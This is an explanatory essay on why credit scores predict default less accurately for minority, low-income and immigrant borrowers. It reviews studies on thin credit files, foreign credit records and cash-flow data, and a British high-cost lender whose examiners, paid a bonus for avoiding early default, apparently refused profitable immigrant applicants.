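A credit score can be less precise for one group because the model fits that group poorly, which Blattner and Nelson call modelling bias, or because the group's credit files contain less useful information, which they call data bias. The word "bias" is slightly misleading here, since neither problem necessarily shifts the group's average score. The distinction matters to lenders because they can fix a model themselves but cannot fill in an applicant's credit file.

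They tested for modelling bias by building their own models from 219 credit-file variables on about 365,000 mortgage applicants. A single model for everyone might fit minorities badly if the variables mean something different for them. The law forbids lenders to use race to correct for that, but researchers may, so they trained separate models for each group. A model might also fit a group badly if that group makes up a small share of the training data, so they reweighted the data to give each group equal influence. Neither change did much to the AUC gap between minority and non-minority applicants. With their best machine-learning method, the gap was 0.047 for the ordinary model, 0.048 with separate models and 0.046 with reweighting.

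Differences in credit files explained more of the accuracy gap. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Past defaults also made people harder to rank. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine kinds of file, based on thickness, past defaults and whether the file included a mortgage. The different mix of files accounted for 46% of the gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants.

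The other half of the gap is harder to explain. It appeared mostly among people with no past lapse in repayment, for whom the score has to predict a first default. One possible explanation is that some first defaults never reach the credit bureaus because the lender does not report to them. The economists tested this for payday loans (small, expensive loans due on the next payday) by adding data from a specialist bureau that covers them, but the gap did not shrink. They also suggest that less stable incomes make default harder to predict for these groups, a problem that more credit history would not remove.

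### From a noisy score to a wrong decision

To see what the imprecision costs, Blattner and Nelson modelled a lender that combines what it knows about an applicant with what it knows about the applicant's group. In the simplest case, with a credit score as the only information, the lender's best estimate is

*x* = (*h* × *s* + *h*₀ × *μ*) / (*h* + *h*₀)

Here *s* is the applicant's creditworthiness as measured by the score, and *μ* is the group's average creditworthiness. The weight *h* is the score's precision, which is one divided by the variance of its noise, and *h*₀ is one divided by the variance of creditworthiness within the group. When the score is noisy, *h* is small and the estimate is closer to the group's average. The full model adds a second signal for everything else the lender sees, such as income and the size of the deposit.

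In an invented example, creditworthiness is the log odds of repaying, with a variance of 1 within each group. The noise has a variance of 0.25 for a precise score and 4 for a noisy one, and the lender refuses anyone with an estimated default risk above 5%.

| | Risk of a typical group member | Risk implied by the applicant's score alone | Estimate with a precise score | Estimate with a noisy score |
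|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant from a riskier group | 11.9% | 1.8% | 2.7%, accepted | 8.3%, refused |
| Applicant from a safer group | 2.9% | 26.9% | 18.2%, refused | 4.7%, accepted |

Noise mainly hurts good applicants when their group's average is worse than the cut-off, and mainly hurts the lender when the average is better. In both cases the lender is using its information correctly.

Fitting the model to real lending requires the default rate of marginal applicants, which Blattner and Nelson estimated from the timing of bank examinations. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, American regulators examine banks every few years on their lending in poorer areas, and banks lend more freely there shortly before an examination. The extra loans go to marginal applicants, so if a bank makes ten more loans than usual and three of them default, the marginal default rate is 30%. The gap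 between the marginal and average default rates then indicates how much the lender knows about its applicants' risk, because if it knew nothing, its average borrower would default as often as its marginal one.

The economists used refinancing loans to test whether lenders held minority borrowers to a stricter standard. They found no sign of this, since marginal minority borrowers defaulted 6.9% of the time and marginal non-minority borrowers 6.3%. The estimate for marginal low-income borrowers, 13.8%, is much less certain because the examinations had only a weak effect on lending to that group.

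In the fitted model, the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that of the noise in other applicants' scores. Blattner and Nelson then asked what would happen if scores were equally precise for both groups but nothing else changed, including the true differences in risk. They call a decision wrong if a lender that knew the applicant's exact chance of default, but not whether the applicant would default, would have decided differently.

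| | Baseline | Equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, minority | 37.4% | 45.4% |
| Approval rate, non-minority | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Wrong refusals, minority | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| Wrong approvals, minority | 14.1% | 5.1% |
| Approval rate, low income | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Approval rate, higher income | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Wrong refusals, low income | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Wrong approvals, low income | 9.9% | 5.5% |

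Making credit scores as precise for minority applicants as for other applicants would close nearly half of the approval gap. Doing the same for low-income applicants would close almost none of their gap and would increase wrong refusals, though lenders would gain by avoiding bad loans. The paper's summary that equal precision roughly halves the disparities is therefore accurate for minority applicants but not for low-income approvals.

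The exercise assumes that lenders are competitive, just break even, and lose 40% of the loan in a default. It ignores interest rates that vary with risk, and it doesn't account for how lenders would get the extra precision.

In a companion exercise, the modelled lender had to decide on the credit score alone. Wrong refusals rose from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants and from 6.2% to 12.6% for low-income applicants. Income, savings and the other things a mortgage lender checks had been making up for part of the score's weakness. Card issuers that decide mostly on the score don't get this correction.

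### What carries over to immigrants

Thin files should make credit scores less reliable for immigrants, as they do for other borrowers. A file with one or two accounts supports only a rough ranking of credit risk. Andrews (2021) notes in *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit Scores* that a single missed payment can also distort the score of anyone with a thin file. When lenders refuse these applicants, their files stay thin and their scores can remain imprecise.

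The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to immigrants. The typical newcomer's file is short and clean, and among non-minority applicants Blattner and Nelson found clean thin files nearly as informative as clean thick ones, with an AUC of 0.827 for thin files and 0.820 to 0.837 for thick ones. But they define thin broadly, as fewer than nine accounts ever or less than ten years of history. An immigrant with six accounts and five years of payments would count as thin but might be easy enough to rank. Scores should be least precise in the first years, and that period can be short. Cookson and colleagues found that only about 30% of people who got their Social Security number at 22 had a credit score that year, but more than 80% had one by 26.

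Modelling bias may matter more for immigrants than it did for minorities. Separate models did not help in Blattner and Nelson's tests because the variables predicted default in much the same way for each group. But the Federal Reserve Board found in 2007 that length of credit history predicts default differently for recent immigrants, so a separate model for them might help.

The lender in the model also knows each group's true average risk, but a real lender does not know it for immigrants. Suppose immigrants' average risk is below the cut-off, as their repayment suggests. A lender that knew this but had only noisy scores would accept most of them and make some bad loans, as with the safer group in the invented example. A lender that assumes immigrants resemble young natives pulls every estimate towards the wrong average and refuses applicants it should accept.

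Immigrants with low credit scores fell behind on payments less often than natives with the same scores, while those with high scores fell behind as often as natives. This pattern is consistent with immigrants having noisy scores and being better credit risks than natives on average, but does not prove it. A noisy score understates the creditworthiness of people at the bottom and overstates it at the top, and a better group average would cancel the overstatement. However, so few people with high scores default that a difference among them would be hard to detect.

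### A better model on the same files

Albanesi and Vamossy's *Credit Scores* (2024) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about models. It uses Experian credit files from 2004 to 2015 for a nationally representative panel of one million households. Its model combines a neural network with many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The model uses 79 variables, all from the credit file, to predict whether a borrower will have a payment at least 90 days late within two years. Albanesi and Vamossy trained it on one quarter's data and tested it on data from eight quarters later, so the training data did not include the outcomes it had to predict.

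They compared the model with a widely used commercial score, which they do not name. The table shows their results beside those of Blattner and Nelson, who made a similar comparison.

| AUC | Commercial score | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| **Blattner and Nelson, mortgage applicants** | | |
| Minority | 0.774 | 0.840 |
| Non-minority | 0.829 | 0.887 |
| Gap | 0.055 | 0.047 |
| **Albanesi and Vamossy, everyone with a file** | | |
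| Minority | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Non-minority | 0.864 | 0.910 |
| Gap | 0.062 | 0.029 |

Machine learning made the ranking more accurate for minority borrowers in both studies. It narrowed the gap slightly in Blattner and Nelson's data and by more than half in Albanesi and Vamossy's. For people in the bottom fifth of incomes, Albanesi and Vamossy found that the gap fell from 0.132 to 0.053.

Albanesi and Vamossy attribute this to the model's better handling of poor data. They count a file as thin if it has less than ten years of history or fewer than three kinds of loan. By this definition, 64% of minority borrowers and 47% of other borrowers have thin files. If minority borrowers had the same mix of thick and thin files as other borrowers, the commercial score's AUC for them would rise by 0.019 and the new model's by only 0.004. Albanesi and Vamossy say this contradicts Blattner and Nelson,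 but both pairs of researchers agree that the same variables matter in every group and that more informative data could help further.

Part of the disagreement may come from the samples. Blattner and Nelson studied people who applied for mortgages. Albanesi and Vamossy studied everyone with a credit file, and about 8% of their observations already had a debt at least 90 days overdue. Predicting trouble for those people is easier than predicting a first default, and of little use to a lender deciding on new applicants. The comparisons also differ in purpose. Blattner and Nelson mostly varied how they trained one kind of model, while Albanesi and Vamossy replaced a commercial score with a more flexible model.

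A more accurate score does not guarantee a group a higher rank, either. Across the whole Experian sample, people in mainly Black and Hispanic postcodes moved up by about one percentile compared with the commercial score. Among people whom the economists could match to mortgage records, which state race directly, Black and Hispanic borrowers lost about one percentile compared with others. Claims that a better model will raise approvals for a particular group should therefore specify which applicants they cover.

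Later work tends to support Albanesi and Vamossy but doesn't settle the question. Zhao and Cochran, of the American research group FinRegLab, compared models on a sample drawn from 750,266 people who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. Machine learning raised the AUC from 0.865 to 0.883 on the same credit-bureau data. At a cut-off of 3%, it raised approvals from 65.2% to 67.7% and accepted fewer people who went on to default. Predictions became more accurate for every group they examined by race, income and credit history. At the higher cut-offs that subprime lenders use, approvals rose less or fell. But the researchers excluded people without a credit score, and their data included few people with little credit history. The dispute is about these people's files.

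The AUC is also a flawed measure of a credit score, because it can improve when low scores cause the defaults they predict. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) found that an additional counted loan inquiry lowers a person's score by five points on average. Among people with earlier lapses, default then rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years, and the lower score seems to have caused some of those defaults. People with clean records showed no such response, so this is less of a worry for newcomers who have never missed a payment.

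None of these studies includes a group of immigrants. Albanesi and Vamossy's result is encouraging for immigrants with several years of payments on file, particularly because length of history carries about half as much weight in their model as in conventional scores. The argument between the two pairs of economists hardly matters for someone who arrived last month, because any given model will give the same answer for everyone with an empty file.

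### Credit records from the home country

Nova Credit, an American company, sells lenders access to newcomers' credit files from their home countries. According to PYMNTS's *Why Global Citizens Need Credit Passports*, the company converts the foreign bureau's raw file into a standard profile that an American lender can use like a domestic score.

Converting foreign credit records is the hard part. Countries differ in what their bureaus collect and when they record a late payment, and Indian scores were calibrated on people who stayed in India. Migration also changes incomes. Someone who had a stable job in Mumbai and never missed a payment may be cleaning offices in New Jersey a year later, or earning five times as much. The record may still rank newcomers well, but a lender has to check that against how they repay after arrival.

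Even a rough record could be valuable. The invented lender from earlier has 600 safer newcomers who each bring in $65 on average and 400 riskier ones who each cost $75, so lending to all of them earns $9,000. If a foreign record looks good for 80% of the safer people and 20% of the riskier ones, lending only to people with good records earns $25,200 (480 × $65 − 80 × $75). The lender would therefore come out ahead if each record cost less than $16.20.

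The lender earns less when coverage is incomplete. If only half of the newcomers have a record and the lender accepts everyone who lacks one, it earns $17,100. Nova Credit's chief executive told PYMNTS that the company finds a history for a much smaller share of Indian consumers than it could. People from countries without a working credit bureau gain nothing, and if the lender refuses everyone without a record, the refusals will follow national origin quite closely.

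The evidence that foreign credit records predict default in the new country comes from the company that sells them. Nova Credit's *Extend Credit to a World of New Customers*, a page for British lenders, describes the product as built for credit risk and carries an endorsement from an executive at HSBC, a customer. The endorsement suggests that a large bank found the service useful, perhaps for attracting wealthy new arrivals, but it doesn't show how many of them repaid. No independent researcher seems to have published a comparison of defaults among newcomers with and without such records. Lenders also differ on whether to accept them. Chase's *building credit for new immigrants* tells customers that some lenders allow a foreign credit check, while many banks may not accept transferred credit in a loan application.

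### Rent, bills and bank accounts

Newcomers start paying rent and phone bills within weeks of arriving, long before most of them have a loan. The Federal Reserve Board suggested in 2007 that bureaus collect records of these payments, and Dodd, writing for the credit bureaus' trade association, has repeated the suggestion with immigrants in mind. Because the bureaus would benefit from having more data to sell, the proposal should be tested, though not dismissed.

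Such records help only to the extent that good and bad risks pay their rent differently. In the invented example, suppose 95% of the safer newcomers and 75% of the riskier ones pay every month for a year. Lending to everyone with a spotless rent record earns $14,550, which is more than the $9,000 from lending to all but much less than the $25,200 from using the foreign record. People will give up a great deal before they risk eviction, so a clean rent record may not do much to separate good risks from bad. Blattner and Nelson's payday-loan test gives a similar reason for caution, because adding a new source of data left the gap between groups unchanged.

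With the applicant's permission, a lender can get more detail from bank accounts, whose balances and transactions show pay arriving, bills going out and how much is left at the end of the month. Zhao and Cochran used this type of data, which lenders call cash-flow data, with each transaction sorted into one of 64 categories. The gains were small. Adding cash-flow data to a machine-learning model that already had credit-bureau data raised the AUC by about 0.002 and approvals at the 3% cut-off by half a percentage point. Adding it to an ordinary credit score raised the AUC by 0.004 and approvals by one point.

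Those numbers cover only people who already had a score and at least one loan, because the researchers needed a loan account to link each person's bank data to a credit file. Bank data adds little when the credit file is already full. Zhao and Cochran, whose study JPMorgan Chase and Capital One funded, believe the gains would be larger for people with little or no history, but say their data cannot confirm it. A related result supports their view. FinRegLab (2025) analysed more than 38,000 small-business loans from two online lenders and found cash-flow data particularly helpful for judging young firms, which, like newcomers, have no long record.

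Cash-flow models could still score immigrants inaccurately. Many immigrants send money home every month, and a model trained mostly on natives might treat a regular transfer abroad as a strain on the budget or fail to identify it. A lender would have to check calibration for newcomers separately, as with any other score.

### Tests on newcomers themselves

There is little research from 2025 and 2026 on how well newcomers' defaults can be predicted. The best independent evidence comes from Cookson and colleagues, who examined how well an existing American score fits immigrants but did not test a remedy. No independent study from those two years seems to have measured default prediction for newcomers to Canada or Britain, with or without home-country records. Lenders in both countries have to rely on vendors' claims or their own unpublished results.

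Work on alternative data elsewhere concerns people who are new to formal credit, most of whom are not immigrants. *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features* (2025) mentions newcomers to cities among the people credit bureaus miss, and tests models that use device characteristics, online shopping and basic personal details. Its Istanbul borrowers are computer-generated, so the results cannot show how real people repay. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reviews lending in sub-Saharan Africa, where mobile-money records take the place of thin bureau coverage. Kenyan borrowers used phone-based loans widely and had to forgo essential expenses less often after a loss of income. This is evidence that such loans help people, but it does not show whether phone records from Nairobi would help a lender in London.

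A lender could produce the missing evidence itself. Andrews reports Blattner's suggestion that banks approve some applicants with low scores and see who repays. For newcomers, the lender would collect foreign records, rent payments or bank data when they apply. To avoid selective labels, it would then lend to a random sample of them without consulting this data. Two years later, it would compare the data with repayment.

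## A British high-cost lender and its immigrant applicants

Lenders could lend to a random sample of the newcomers they would normally refuse and see whether they repay, but few are willing to. One British lender produced similar evidence unintentionally because it assigned applicants to its staff by rotation. Some staff were more lenient than others, so chance decided whether a borderline applicant got a loan. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) used the lender's records in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* and found that it earned almost four times as much from borderline immigrants as from borderline natives.

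About 40% of the applicants were immigrants, so this evidence concerns immigrants directly. Employees, not a default-risk model, made the lending decisions. But the lender based part of their pay on early default. Some models are also trained to predict early default, and they can make the same mistakes.

### Small loans and repeat customers

The lender, which the economists do not name, made short-term unsecured loans of £200 to £2,000 to people with poor credit records. It had 24 branches and also took applications online and by phone. First loans averaged just under £300 and lasted five and a half months, with weekly payments and interest averaging about 600% a year.

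A customer who had kept up payments for a month could "top up" the loan by borrowing back up to the original amount. Most of the profit came from customers who did this over the next one to two years. Repayment of the first loan accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much the lender eventually earned from each customer, while the number of loans the customer took out accounted for 41%.

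In a branch, a receptionist took the applicant's details, including nationality, and the lender assigned a loan examiner by rotation. Natives could get any examiner working that day. Immigrants got one who shared their ethnic background, so a Polish applicant would see one of the Polish-speaking examiners. The lender did this to put applicants at ease and to judge them more accurately. The examiner looked at the credit report, asked about income and work, and decided on the spot. The examiner could accept or refuse any applicant whose credit score was above a minimum, but the lender fixed the amount, the interest rate and the repayment schedule.

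Examiners earned a salary and a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. They earned nothing from a customer's later borrowing. Paying them on long-run profit would have been difficult because the six-month turnover rate among examiners was 62%.

The data cover 45,507 first-time applications that 254 examiners handled between May 2012 and December 2014. Two thirds of the applicants took out a loan. Of these borrowers, 35% defaulted on the first loan and 44% topped it up. Dobbie and colleagues measured long-run profit across all of a customer's loans, as everything the customer paid the lender up to February 2015 minus everything the lender paid out to that customer. The average was £267 per borrower, or £177 per applicant if people who got no loan count as zero. The measure leaves out staff, premises and other running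 costs.

### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, a way to detect bias from the results of decisions. If a lender holds everyone to the same standard, the least promising immigrant it accepts should be about as profitable as the least promising native it accepts. If the immigrant is more profitable, the lender has held immigrants to a stricter standard and could earn more by relaxing it. Coots and colleagues also use profit to judge the prices that an American online lender charged.

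The test works only for marginal applicants. Average profits mislead for the same reason as average default rates. *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes this flaw.

In the British data, comparing average profits gives a very inaccurate measure of bias. Among people who took out loans, immigrants brought in £102 more than natives on average, less than a fifth of the gap at the margin. Women brought in about £100 more than men on average, which would suggest that examiners held women to a stricter standard, but women and men were equally profitable at the margin.

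Statisticians have also tried to estimate each group's distribution of risk and the lender's cut-off together, without random assignment. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out that the results then depend partly on the assumed shape of those distributions. Dobbie and colleagues avoided that kind of assumption by using rotation.

### From an examiner's leniency to the profit on marginal applicants

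Suppose a lender assigns applicants by rotation to two examiners, so that each sees 100 natives and 100 immigrants. The strict examiner lends to 60 people in each group and the lenient one to 70. The profits in this table are invented, but the last column is close to what the economists found.

| | Total profit, strict examiner (60 loans) | Total profit, lenient examiner (70 loans) | Profit from the 10 extra loans | Profit per marginal applicant |
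|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natives | £15,000 | £17,000 | £2,000 | £200 |
| Immigrants | £16,000 | £23,700 | £7,700 | £770 |

Because rotation gives both examiners the same mix of applicants, the 60 people whom either would accept bring each examiner about the same profit. Subtracting one total from the other removes them. What remains is the profit on the ten extra people, and dividing by ten gives the profit on a marginal applicant. As a formula,

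marginal profit = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (*S*₁ − *S*₀)

where *A* is the average profit per applicant, *S* is the share of applicants who get a loan, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the lenient and the strict examiner. In the table, the average profit per loan is £305 for immigrants and £246 for natives, a gap of £59, while the gap at the margin is £570.

This comparison gets around the problem of selective labels. The 30 people whom both examiners refused bring in nothing under either examiner, so they drop out of the subtraction and nobody has to guess how they would have behaved. The lender observes what happened to the marginal applicants because the lenient examiner accepted them, and it doesn't need to know which individuals they were. Blattner and Nelson used the timing of American bank examinations for the same purpose, but in their study the extra loans came from changes within one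 bank over time.

With 254 examiners, the calculation averages over many such pairs. Dobbie and colleagues measured each examiner's leniency by the share of their applicants who took out a loan, relative to other applicants of the same nationality group in the same branch and month. For each applicant, they calculated this share from the examiner's other applicants, so that the applicant's own result could not influence it. The most lenient examiner's share was 36 percentage points above the strictest one's. The typical combination of branch, month and nationality had only two examiners, so the comparisons were often narrow.

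To give the right answer, the method requires that examiners see similar applicants and affect profit only through the decision to lend. The records support the first condition, since a joint test found no overall link between an examiner's leniency and the applicants' recorded traits. The second is plausible here because examiners met each applicant once, could not set loan terms and were legally barred from giving advice.

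The assumption most open to doubt is that examiners differ only in how many people they accept, not in whom they prefer, so that a lenient examiner would accept anyone a strict one accepts. If one examiner favours parents and another favours people with steady jobs, subtracting their totals no longer isolates marginal applicants. Examiners who were lenient with natives tended to be lenient with immigrants too, which supports the assumption but does not prove that they ranked individuals in the same order.

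### What marginal applicants earned the lender

The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Marginal applicants | Natives | Immigrants | Difference | Range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run profit | £197 | £767 | £570 | £230 to £910 |
| Default on the first loan | 45.3% | 42.8% | −2.5 points | −25 to +20 points |

If the examiners had accepted ten more marginal immigrants in place of ten marginal natives, the lender would have collected about £5,700 more. The estimate is imprecise, but even the bottom of its range is larger than the profit on a marginal native. Marginal applicants aged 32 or over also earned the lender £348 more than younger marginal applicants.

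Examiners seem to have refused too many people of every kind. Marginal applicants as a whole brought in £334, compared with £267 for the average borrower. If a lender ranked applicants by profit, its marginal customers would be its least profitable. Running costs would lower both figures, but they would reverse the order only if they were much higher for marginal applicants.

The data show no clear difference in early default, the measure that mattered to the examiners, between marginal immigrant and non-immigrant applicants. But the estimate is imprecise. The data are consistent with immigrants defaulting anywhere from far less often to far more often than non-immigrants, so they do not show that the two rates were equal.

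### A bonus for avoiding early default

Dobbie and colleagues trace the bias to the bonus. In their model, an examiner accepts an applicant when

*b* × *β* × (expected long-run profit) ≥ *t*

Here *b* is the strength of the bonus, *t* is the examiner's own threshold for approving a loan, and *β* measures how much of a group's long-run profit shows up in the short-run results that determine the bonus. The formula implies that the examiner demands a long-run profit of at least *t* / (*b* × *β*). If *β* is lower for immigrants, they must meet a higher minimum, even if the examiner dislikes nobody and judges everyone's chance of early default correctly. Taken literally, the estimates of £197 and £767 imply that *β* was almost four times as high for natives as for immigrants.

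A lack of savings could explain a low *β*. Someone with an irregular income and no savings may default on a first loan after one bad month, while others in the same position get through it and keep borrowing for two years. Immigrants in the data had lower credit scores than natives with the same income, which fits this explanation. The economists could not test it further because they had no records of income and spending over time.

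As the model implies, predicted long-run profit was £38 higher for immigrants than for natives with the same predicted risk of early default. There was no such gap between women and men, and no bias against women.

The examiners also made decisions as if they were trying to avoid default rather than make a profit. Dobbie and colleagues sorted them into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group refused 8.5 more of every 100 applicants than the most lenient group. Its default rate was 2.3 percentage points lower, but it earned £29 less per applicant, so the extra people it refused would have brought in an average of about £340 each. With the same number of refusals, a machine-learning model would have cut the default rate by 4.8 points, and refusing people at random would have cut it by only about 0.2 points. The examiners clearly had some skill at avoiding default, but Dobbie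 and colleagues are generous in calling them nearly as good as the model.

Prejudice explains the bias less well. Immigrants usually met an examiner from their own ethnic background, and the examiners tended to be older, yet they also held older applicants to a higher standard. False stereotypes often exaggerate a real difference between groups, but immigrants were 2.1 times as likely as natives to be in the top quarter of predicted profit, so exaggerating that difference would have favoured them. Examiners did not seem to lose the bias with experience, as they might if they were learning from their mistakes. Competition did not seem to reduce it either, since the gap was about as large in London, where there were many rival lenders, as elsewhere.

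The bonus is therefore the best explanation available, but the evidence for it is indirect. A change in the bonus that changed who got loans would be much stronger evidence. The lender adjusted the bonus terms slightly during the period, but Dobbie and colleagues could not compare results under different terms because of confidentiality.

### Why a default model would repeat the error

Replacing the examiners with a model may not remove this bias. A model trained to predict early default would have the same target as the examiners, and would probably predict it more accurately.

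Suppose two applicants each have a 45% chance of defaulting on a first loan, and a default costs the lender £200. If the first applicant repays, she will borrow once or twice more and bring in £200 in total. If the second repays, he will keep topping up his loan and bring in £600. The expected profit is £20 on the first (0.55 × £200 − 0.45 × £200) and £240 on the second (0.55 × £600 − 0.45 × £200). The break-even default risk is 50% for the first and 75% for the second. A model of early default correctly gives both applicants a 45% risk, so a lender with a cut-off of 40% refuses them both.

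The predicted default rates are accurate in each group, so checking calibration would not reveal the problem, and reducing noise would not fix it. The lender is predicting default when it should be predicting profit, and immigrants lose by this if more of them resemble the second applicant. No single cut-off on default risk can be right for customers whose value to the lender differs so much. Raising the cut-off to 60% would bring in both applicants, but it would also bring in people like the first with a risk of 55%, on whom the lender loses money.

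The lender could not pay examiners a larger bonus for immigrants, because anti-discrimination law bars the use of ethnicity in lending decisions. British law also forbids discrimination against minorities even when it rests on accurate statistics, as Dobbie and colleagues noted in the 2018 working-paper version of *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*. A bonus for avoiding early default applies to every applicant alike, so a legal challenge would have to rest on disparate impact. The bonus would be harder to justify if it also lost the lender money.

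### A model trained on long-run profit

Dobbie and colleagues trained a machine-learning model, made up of many small decision trees, to predict the long-run profit from lending to each applicant. They trained it on a random subset of borrowers. When they evaluated it, they again faced the problem of selective labels.

They solved this by using the approvals of lenient examiners, a method that researchers had earlier applied to bail judges. They started with the applicants accepted by the most lenient fifth of examiners, since the lender knew how all of those loans had turned out. They then removed the applicants with the lowest predicted profit until the share of refusals matched that of a stricter group of examiners. Because of the rotation, the stricter examiners had seen similar applicants, so the profit on the people the model kept could be compared with the profit the stricter examiners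 actually made.

The table shows the effect of refusing 8.5% of applicants in addition to those the most lenient examiners refused. The profit column uses a model that predicted profit, and the default column uses a separate model that predicted default.

| Who or what chooses the extra refusals | Change in profit per applicant | Change in default rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter examiners | −£29 | −2.3 |
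| The credit score | +£9 | −0.5 |
| Model without nationality, age and sex | +£33 | −3.9 |
| Model with all variables | +£38 | −4.8 |

The credit score did little better than chance at predicting default. The lender had bought it from a credit bureau that calibrated it on the whole credit market, and the lender's customers came from the riskiest part of that market.

Because the model can only refuse people whom a lenient examiner accepted, this method provides no evidence about immigrants whom every examiner would have turned away. Some of them may also have been good customers.

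In a different calculation, which produced the study's better-known results, Dobbie and colleagues estimate that the model would have earned the lender £163 more per applicant on marginal decisions, a gain of 61%, and £55 more per applicant on all decisions, a gain of 21%. To include people who never got a loan, they assumed that the model predicted the profit from those people perfectly and that examiners had no useful information beyond what the lender recorded. These assumptions favour the model because its own predictions are part of the measure of its success.

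The percentages are also hard to interpret, because they divide a gain per applicant by the average profit per borrower, £267. A gain of £55 is about 31% of the £177 that the lender earned per applicant. The 2018 version used profit per applicant as the base for the overall figure and reported a gain of 30%. The comparison with lenient examiners' approvals is more reliable, because it uses the results of real loans.

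Dobbie and colleagues do not say whether the model behind the 61% and 21% figures used nationality, which a lender could not lawfully use. In the comparison with stricter examiners, leaving out nationality, age and sex reduced the gain only from £38 to £33, so most of the gain does not depend on them.

Other variables seem to carry much of the same information as nationality. In the 2018 appendix, predicted profit was £95 higher for immigrants than for natives with the same credit score, age, sex and marital status. When the economists also accounted for the other recorded facts, such as the size of the loan requested, existing debts and months lived in Britain, it was £15 higher for natives. Months in Britain is a very close proxy for being an immigrant. If the restricted model kept that variable, it still used much of the information that leaving out nationality was meant to remove. Here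 the proxy would probably have raised immigrants' chances of getting a loan, but a lender would still have to defend its use.

Unlike the examiners, the full model did not undervalue immigrants. Immigrants and natives with the same predicted profit brought in similar actual profits.

Profit takes longer to measure than early default, which a lender can measure after a few months. This lender needed one to two years to see most of a customer's value, and by then its prices, competitors and applicants may have changed. It could shorten the wait by training its model on an early predictor of profit, such as whether the customer tops up the loan, as long as it checks that this works equally well for immigrants.

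### How firm the estimate is

Immigrants might be riskier in a way that the profit figures don't reflect, for example because many would default together in a recession. Investors allow for this kind of risk by discounting future income more heavily. Dobbie and colleagues discounted natives' profits at 10% a year and immigrants' profits at a higher rate. The profit gap remained statistically significant when the immigrants' rate was 50 percentage points higher, which they equate to assuming that lending to immigrants is more than seven times as risky. It lost significance only when the rate was 110 points higher.

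The 2018 version gives the results of several other checks. Its main estimate of the gap is £566, almost the same as the published estimate.

| Check | Extra profit on marginal immigrants | Statistically significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Count approvals instead of loans taken out | £612 | Yes |
| Discount everyone's profits at 50% a year | £246 | Yes |
| Discount immigrants' profits by an extra 50 points | £307 | Yes |
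| Weight immigrants to resemble natives in recorded traits | £365 | No |
| Give every examiner equal weight | £356 | No |
| Measure leniency separately for immigrants and natives | £697 | No |

Marginal immigrant applicants were more profitable in every row, but the largest gap is nearly three times the smallest. The last two checks rely on few applications per examiner, so they are too imprecise to confirm or contradict the result. With this evidence, a lender could be fairly confident that it was too strict with immigrants, but should not budget for a gain of £570 on each one.

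Differences in running costs are unlikely to explain the gap, because serving an immigrant would have to cost several hundred pounds more than serving a native, and first loans averaged only £290.

The size of the bias probably differs at other lenders. A bank that makes car loans at 8% interest profits mainly from people who repay on schedule, so early default is more closely related to long-run profit, and a target based on default should do less harm. But this lender matched immigrants with examiners of the same background, and prejudice may matter more at lenders that don't.

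The rule trained on profit was only simulated, and the lender never used it. In practice, applicants might learn which answers get a loan, and customers whom examiners used to refuse might behave differently from those in the training data. The model also lacks whatever an examiner learns from talking to an applicant in person. Its predictions held up on borrowers whom the economists had kept out of the training data, but examiners had approved all of those people.

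### The dispute over outcome tests

Economists have since argued about what outcome tests with randomly assigned decision-makers can prove. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2023) shows that these tests may fail to identify bias even when the researcher knows the outcomes of marginal cases perfectly. The test is logically valid if each decision-maker applies one cut-off to each group, apart from differences that the researcher can observe and account for. If the cut-off also depends on things that only the decision-maker sees, the test can suggest bias where there is none, miss bias that exists, or point to the wrong group.

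Suppose an examiner demands an expected profit of £400 from most applicants but only £100 from those who seem desperate, and treats natives and immigrants alike. If most marginal natives seem desperate and most marginal immigrants do not, the marginal immigrants will be more profitable. The test will then suggest bias against immigrants, even though the examiner was responding to how desperate applicants seemed.

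Canay and colleagues note that the main definition of bias in the British study belongs to the valid class, because the model allows the cut-off to vary only by examiner and group. The bonus explanation gives a reason to doubt that real examiners behaved this way. If examiners avoid people who are likely to default early, a native with an irregular income would also face the higher cut-off. The bias would then be against people with unstable finances, many of whom are immigrants.

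This matters more for judging the examiners than for judging the lender's losses. If marginal immigrants brought in £570 more, the lender was losing money by refusing them, whatever the examiners' motives. But the calculation isolates marginal applicants only if the examiners ranked applicants in broadly the same order, and Canay and colleagues point out that flexible models of decision-making undermine this assumption as well.

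Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, defends a broader use of the test. He assumes only that the decision-maker ranks people somehow, and he defines bias as any departure from accurate prediction of the outcome that the decision-maker is supposed to care about. On this definition, a difference at the margin is enough to show bias, whether it comes from prejudice, mistaken beliefs or accurate prediction of the wrong outcome. The British examiners would be an example of the last of these, since they predicted early default when the lender's interest was profit. The two papers disagree mainly about what to call bias, and on Hull's definition the lender's result holds without assuming one cut-off per group.

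*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) relaxes the assumptions in another way, by replacing fixed cut-offs with curves that give the chance of approval at each level of risk. The test therefore allows for decision-makers who differ from one another and are somewhat inconsistent.

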